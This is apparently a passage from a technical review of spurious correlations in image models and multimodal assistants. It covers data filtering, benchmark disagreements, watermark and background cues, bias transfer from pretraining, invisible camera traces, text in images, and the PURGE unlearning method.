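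| Data selected from CommonPool | Images | ImageNet | Average on shifted versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| LAION's filtering rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| Best 30% by caption match | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| Best caption match and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% |

In Gadre and colleagues' experiments, the choice of images affected general accuracy much more than their number did. A model trained on the best filter's selection, about a ninth of the images, was 6.9 points more accurate on ImageNet and 6.7 points more accurate on the shifted images than a model trained on all of them. When the researchers chose subsets at random instead, shrinking the dataset made little difference until only a small fraction remained.

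The difference in accuracy between ordinary and shifted images stayed at about 11 points in every row. This suggests that filtering helped the model recognise objects overall, without specifically protecting it against the changes in the shifted images. Most of those changes have nothing to do with backgrounds, so the experiment does not show whether filtering weakens links such as the one between polar bears and snow. The results for filtered models on CounterAnimal were similarly mixed.

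### Why did CounterAnimal give the opposite ranking?

Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded from CounterAnimal that larger networks help but more data does not, nearly the reverse of what Sarridis and colleagues found.

The two studies mostly agree about the amount of data when they cover the same range. CounterAnimal found that training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduced the accuracy drop by one or two points. The difference on UrbanCars is similarly small, with models averaging 60.3% when trained on LAION-400M and 62.2% when trained on LAION-2B. Sarridis and colleagues found a strong correlation because they also included datasets with a few million to a hundred million images. Both results are consistent with more data helping a lot at first and much less beyond a few hundred million images. The 14-point gains for ViT-B/32 are the main exception.

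The studies probably disagree about parameters mainly because they measured different things. CounterAnimal averages accuracy over 45 animals, and the model chooses among 1,000 classes. A model that slightly favours the words "polar bear" gains on one animal and loses on a few others, so such preferences largely cancel out. UrbanCars has only two answers and reports only the worst group, so the same kind of preference can largely determine the score. Larger models also show a smaller accuracy drop on CounterAnimal, in large part because they are better at recognition in general. CounterAnimal therefore makes larger models seem less reliant on backgrounds than they are, while UrbanCars makes their features seem worse than they are.

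The next most likely reason the two studies differ is the number of spurious features. CounterAnimal varies only the background, while UrbanCars also varies an object beside the car. On UrbanCars images where only the background misleads, performance had a correlation of 0.49 with parameter count, nearly as high as when nothing misleads. The studies agree in this case and diverge mainly when the object beside the car, such as a cow or fire hydrant, is misleading. Larger models may recognise the object more readily and so give it more influence, but nobody tested this directly.

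Prompts and the choice of models explain a smaller part. With standard templates, the UrbanCars correlation with size rose from zero to weakly positive, still well below the 0.49 for CelebA. The SigLIP families account for most of the average loss in the matched comparisons, but the CounterAnimal results on size come mainly from CLIP models trained on LAION. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the largest also beat the smallest on UrbanCars, by 5.6 points. Pasted images might also put larger models at a disadvantage. On Waterbirds, which also uses pasted images, Setlur and colleagues found that the zero-shot gap did not narrow with size, but they tested only three networks, too few to tell.

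## Does better pretraining remove spurious features or replace them with others?

Better pretraining usually weakens a model's reliance on a spurious feature without removing it. Some pretrained models also use cues they would never have learned from the task data, such as traces a camera leaves in an image. There are few clear cases where reliance on one cue falls while reliance on another rises. Some apparent cases are misleading, because a cue can cause more errors without influencing the model more.

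### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues tested a wide range of networks on ImageNet-W, their carton watermark test. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the original validation photographs of cartons, which have no watermark, compared with 76% of images across all classes.

The table shows how the watermark changed accuracy, in percentage points. SEER and MAE are methods of pretraining without labels, and Greedy Soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned CLIP models. All networks except the two CLIP models were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet.

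| Network | Pretraining data beyond ImageNet | Drop, all classes | Rise, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 26.7 | 40 |
| RegNet 32GF | none | 14.1 | 32 |
| ViT-B/32 | none | 8.7 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 6.2 | 34 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE | none | 3.5 | 30 |
| RegNet 32GF, SEER | 1 billion Instagram images | 6.5 | 18 |
| ViT-B/32, Greedy Soup | OpenAI's captioned images | 6.5 | 16 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | OpenAI's captioned images | 4.4 | 12 |
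| CLIP ViT-H/14, zero-shot | LAION-2B | 3.6 | 16 |

Among the networks trained only on ImageNet, the overall drop shrinks from 26.7 points to 3.5 as networks get larger and newer, but the rise on cartons stays at 30 points or more, so they still treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Pretraining on other images roughly halved the rise. Some of it remained, probably because the web data has the same correlation. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too. Pretraining therefore never fully removed this cue, and these results give no sign that another replaced it.

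The two measures also capture different things. When Li and colleagues added the watermark, the average predicted probability of "carton" rose by 7.56 points for ResNet-50 but by only 0.01 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP's accuracy still fell by 4.4 points, so nearly all of its new errors must have been predictions of other classes. The watermark may have hidden part of the object, or CLIP may have associated the writing with things other than cartons. The rise on cartons better measures the learned association between the watermark and cartons, although it comes from only 50 photographs.

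### Do pretrained networks exchange one cue for another?

Li and colleagues also tested the same networks for reliance on backgrounds and textures. They measured reliance on backgrounds by how much accuracy fell when an object's background changed from one typical of its class to one from a random class. The clearest case of one spurious feature replacing another was in networks pretrained on SWAG's 3.6 billion Instagram images.

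| Network | Rise, cartons | Background drop |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 26 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, linear probe | 18 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, fine-tuned | 24 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 34 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L/16, SWAG, linear probe | 6 | 7.3 |
| ViT-L/16, SWAG, fine-tuned | 20 | 2.9 |

With a linear probe, the smaller SWAG network relied less on the watermark than the ImageNet network, but its background drop was almost twice as large. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network instead brought its background drop below the ImageNet network's, but the watermark regained most of its effect. The larger SWAG network shows a similar pattern. Whether pretraining seems to replace one cue with another can therefore depend on how researchers adapt the network to the task. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the network more about ImageNet's objects but also trains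 all its layers on images of the watermarked cartons.

Li and colleagues also count SEER and two averaged CLIP models as relying more on backgrounds, but these models' background drops grew by only 0.4 to 0.9 points.

The evidence about texture is weaker still. One test uses style transfer to repaint photographs in the style of artworks, which replaces their texture. A larger drop from ordinary ImageNet accuracy counts as greater reliance on texture. Greedy Soup's accuracy dropped by 59.6 points, compared with 57.2 for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32, but it started from a higher accuracy and recognised more of the repainted images (21.4% against 18.8%). The fine-tuned SWAG ViT-L/16 also had a larger drop than its ImageNet counterpart, although it recognised more of the repainted images (24.6% against 18.2%). Neither result is good evidence that better pretraining replaces other spurious features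 with texture.

### Why removing one cue can expose another

The name "Whac-A-Mole" comes mainly from Li and colleagues' UrbanCars experiments with methods for reducing reliance on spurious features. They trained a ResNet-50 with group DRO but gave it labels for only one of the two spurious features. With background labels, the drop caused by a misleading background shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, while the drop caused by a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With object labels, the object drop shrank from 11.0 to 0.5 and the background drop grew from 15.4 to 31.4.

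*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field lacks a theory of when this happens. Simple addition can produce it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier adds evidence from the car, the background and the second object, and the log-odds of the right answer are

$$m+2.94\,b+2.94\,c,\qquad m\sim\mathcal N(4.5,\,3^2).$$

Here $m$ is the evidence from the car. The values $b$ and $c$ represent the background and the object, and each is $+1$ when its cue matches the car and $-1$ when it misleads. The weight 2.94 is the log-odds of a cue that is right 95% of the time. We now remove the background term and leave everything else unchanged.

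| Surroundings | Uses both cues | Background term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Only the background misleads | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| Only the object misleads | 93.3% | 69.8% |
| Both mislead | 32.2% | 69.8% |

Accuracy falls by 23.5 points when only the object is misleading. Its weight has not changed, but a matching background no longer cancels out the object's effect.

Li and colleagues' reported accuracies fit this explanation. Averaged over matching and misleading backgrounds, a misleading object lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by about 2.8 for the ordinary network and 2.9 for the network trained with background labels. The background's effect fell from about 3.1 to 1.3. These are rough estimates from a small test set, but they suggest that group DRO mostly removed the background cue without strengthening the object cue. When both cues were misleading,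 it also reduced the drop in accuracy from 68.5 to 56.5 points.

Some methods do make a model rely more on a spurious cue. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. On UrbanCars, it raised the background drop from 15.3 to 45.0 points and the background's effect in log-odds from about 3.0 to 4.9. This could be because CutMix rewards the network for predicting a class from any patch, including scenery.

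Pretraining could expose a cue in the same way. If a larger CLIP model relied less on the background, a misleading object would cause more errors even if the model gave it no extra weight. This might partly explain why parameter count is less strongly linked to UrbanCars accuracy when the object is misleading.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoids the problem by handling all the known cues together. It trains one final layer for each way of altering the images, such as swapping the backgrounds, and another classifier to set each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were. The method works only for cues that someone has already identified. The 2024 review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known cues can lead a model to rely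 on unknown ones, and that it remains unclear how best to address them when fine-tuning a pretrained network.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A pretrained network can also bring a spurious feature into a task whose data do not contain it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested this by planting a cue. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, which span 118 classes, and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. They then adapted it to other datasets without yellow squares and measured how often adding a square to a test image turned a right answer into a wrong one:

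$$P\big(C(T(x))\ne y\ \big|\ C(x)=y\big).$$

$C$ is the classifier and $T$ adds the square. Any added square can cause a few errors, so the baseline is the result for a network pretrained on unaltered images.

Planting the square in pretraining images made the adapted networks more sensitive to it on a range of tasks. The effect was stronger after retraining only the last layer than after fine-tuning the whole network. It appeared even when few pretraining images contained the square, and adding the square to more images did not consistently strengthen it. In a test with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the other architectures were less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, so the main results may overstate the problem for them.

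Clean data may not remove such a cue because, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, training a linear classifier never changes its weights in directions that the new images don't contain. Here, the unchanged weight is harmful rather than useful.

Adding yellow squares evenly across the classes of the new dataset encourages the model to ignore them. This removed the planted bias with full fine-tuning but not with frozen features, perhaps because those features mixed the square with information that the new task needed.

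Natural cues were harder to remove. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell young faces from old ones using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. They then fine-tuned it on new faces, with 2,500 in each group. Even after full fine-tuning, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data. In another experiment, the dogs in the pretraining images always appeared with people and the cats never did. After fine-tuning on 485 cats and 485 dogs without people, the network was still highly sensitive to whether a person was present.

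Those experiments exaggerated the bias in the pretraining data, but ordinary ImageNet pretraining had a similar effect. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of ImageNet-pretrained networks shifted strongly towards particular classes, while those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. A yellow circle resembling a tennis ball gave the same result. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, so these patterns were core features in pretraining and became spurious only in the new task.

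These results are the clearest evidence in this section that pretraining can add a cue. They don't show that it replaces one cue with another, because Salman and colleagues did not test whether pretraining also made the networks rely less on other cues.

### Traces of cameras and image processing

Networks use some cues that people can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras, resizing and JPEG compression leave in an image's pixels in *Invisible Shortcuts*. These traces can correlate with the image's subject. In LAION, for example, photographs captioned as football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

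To measure their effect on predictions, Stojnić and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar labelled images in a network's feature space. In one test, images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image and all others had different processing. In a second test, they reversed this. The score is the difference between the two accuracies:

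$$\Delta=|A_{\text{helpful}}-A_{\text{misleading}}|.$$

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the difference was 2.7 points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. A similar test with photographs from smartphones and digital cameras gave 3.5 points. These effects are small for tests designed to make the traces help or mislead the model as much as possible. The features still contained a good deal of information about the traces. A linear classifier using the features identified which of six compression settings an image had 37.3% of the time (16.7% by chance) and the camera's maker 23.8% of the time (11.1% by chance).

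The closest evidence of replacement across pretraining sets comes from comparing ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k. Stojnić and colleagues tested ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and FlexiViT networks, and all were more sensitive to image processing when pretrained on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k. In earlier tests, pretraining on ImageNet-21k had made networks rely less on the Waterbirds background and on ImageNet's visible spurious features. The same change in pretraining data can therefore reduce reliance on visible cues while increasing sensitivity to invisible ones, although these studies did not test both on the same networks.

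Stojnić and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger link between compression and class in ImageNet-21k. They measured this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 for a perfect association, and found 0.067 for ImageNet-21k and 0.047 for ImageNet-1k. Part of that gap is a statistical artefact, because with so many classes even unrelated labels would give about 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. Correcting for this gives roughly 0.053 and 0.038, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger link.

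Controlled experiments support the explanation better. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training images so that each class favoured one of 22 compression settings. The stronger they made this link, the more compression affected predictions. They also trained CLIP models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images in which the link between camera settings and caption topics was weak, natural or strong. Strengthening the link made the models more sensitive to the camera and worse at recognising objects. The sets were the same size, so the difference must have come from their composition.

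Among widely used encoders, they compared three kinds:

- **Trained on captions:** CLIP, SigLIP and a ConvNeXt
- **Trained on class labels:** ViT and ConvNeXt
- **Trained without labels or captions:** DINO and DINOv2

The DINO models were less sensitive than the others. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is because they don't learn to predict labels or captions, a task the traces can make easier. But DINOv2 also trains on images with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey. When the researchers added these changes to the training of an ordinary ResNet-50, the effect of JPEG compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points and that of resizing from 4.2 to 1.8. The altered training images may account for much of DINOv2's advantage.

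Unlike Li and colleagues, another study found that reducing reliance on one cue also reduced reliance on others. It trained a linear layer on top of frozen features to hide the compression setting, and the resulting features were also less sensitive to resizing and to the camera used. Compression, resizing and cameras all affect fine pixel detail, so a network may detect them through the same features. A background and an object such as a fire hydrant have less in common, so a classifier can stop relying on one while still relying on the other.

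### Words written in the picture

Text is an unusual cue because reading it is useful during CLIP's pretraining. A web caption for a photograph of a bakery may repeat the name on the shop sign, so recognising the letters helps match the picture to its caption. But when the task is to name the object, the word "teapot" printed on a mug can mislead the model.

In *From What to How*, linear classifiers were less affected by written words than CLIP's text-based classifier was, but more affected by visual spurious features. Changing the classifier replaced one weakness with another, even though the image features stayed the same.

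Larger CLIP models separated real objects from misleading text more reliably, but the problem persisted even in ViT-H/14. Descriptions such as "an image of a teapot" also worked better than the class name alone, perhaps because a bare word more closely resembles the writing in the picture. This change is easy to make, but it helped less with ambiguous names such as "crane".

### Spurious cues in multimodal assistants

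Assistants built on multimodal language models often receive images through an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, so they may inherit its associations. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, compared the associations of several encoders. For a set of images and a search term, they had another model caption every image and counted how often each described attribute appeared. They then calculated

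$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the share of the encoder's highest-ranked images with attribute $e$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ is its share of the whole set.

When used to search a collection of face photographs for "person", the encoders favoured different attributes. With AIMv2, smiling faces were 12.3 points more common among the top results than in the collection. With a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, they were 8.7 points less common. SigLIP favoured smiling women by 7.7 points. Parent and colleagues could compare 15 associations with those in a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction in both. The exception was the LAION model's association with smiling, which became slightly positive.

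Replacing one encoder with another can therefore change which attributes the model favours. The encoders differ in design, training method and data, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. It also ranks only pictures of people, and a model that ranks smiling faces higher may still recognise people who aren't smiling.

In an assistant, a spurious association can lead to a description of something that isn't there. A kitchen scene might prompt it to mention a kettle, for example. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove such associations from LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. One version of its method, PURGE, sorts images by whether the object is present and whether its usual surroundings are:

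| | Usual surroundings absent | Usual surroundings present |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | train to keep the answer "yes" | use only for testing |
| Object absent | use only for testing | train to stop answering "yes" |

Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda L_{\text{forget}}.$$

The first term preserves correct answers about objects that are present. The second penalises answers that the surroundings alone suggest, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The paper reports fewer invented objects and fewer errors from spurious correlations for all the models. Its tests include MM-SpuBench, a benchmark for spurious correlations, and CHAIR and POPE, which test whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

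PURGE freezes the image encoder and trains only a small set of weights added to the language model and the part that passes image features to it. Some of the errors must therefore be correctable without better image features, as last-layer retraining showed for Waterbirds. A reduction in invented objects is convincing only if the assistant still reports the real ones, because answering "no" more often would also reduce invented objects.

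The three assistants have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and come from different model generations, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of size. To test whether larger assistants make fewer such errors, a study would need to compare different sizes of model from one family, with the same image encoder and training data, and count invented and missed objects separately.
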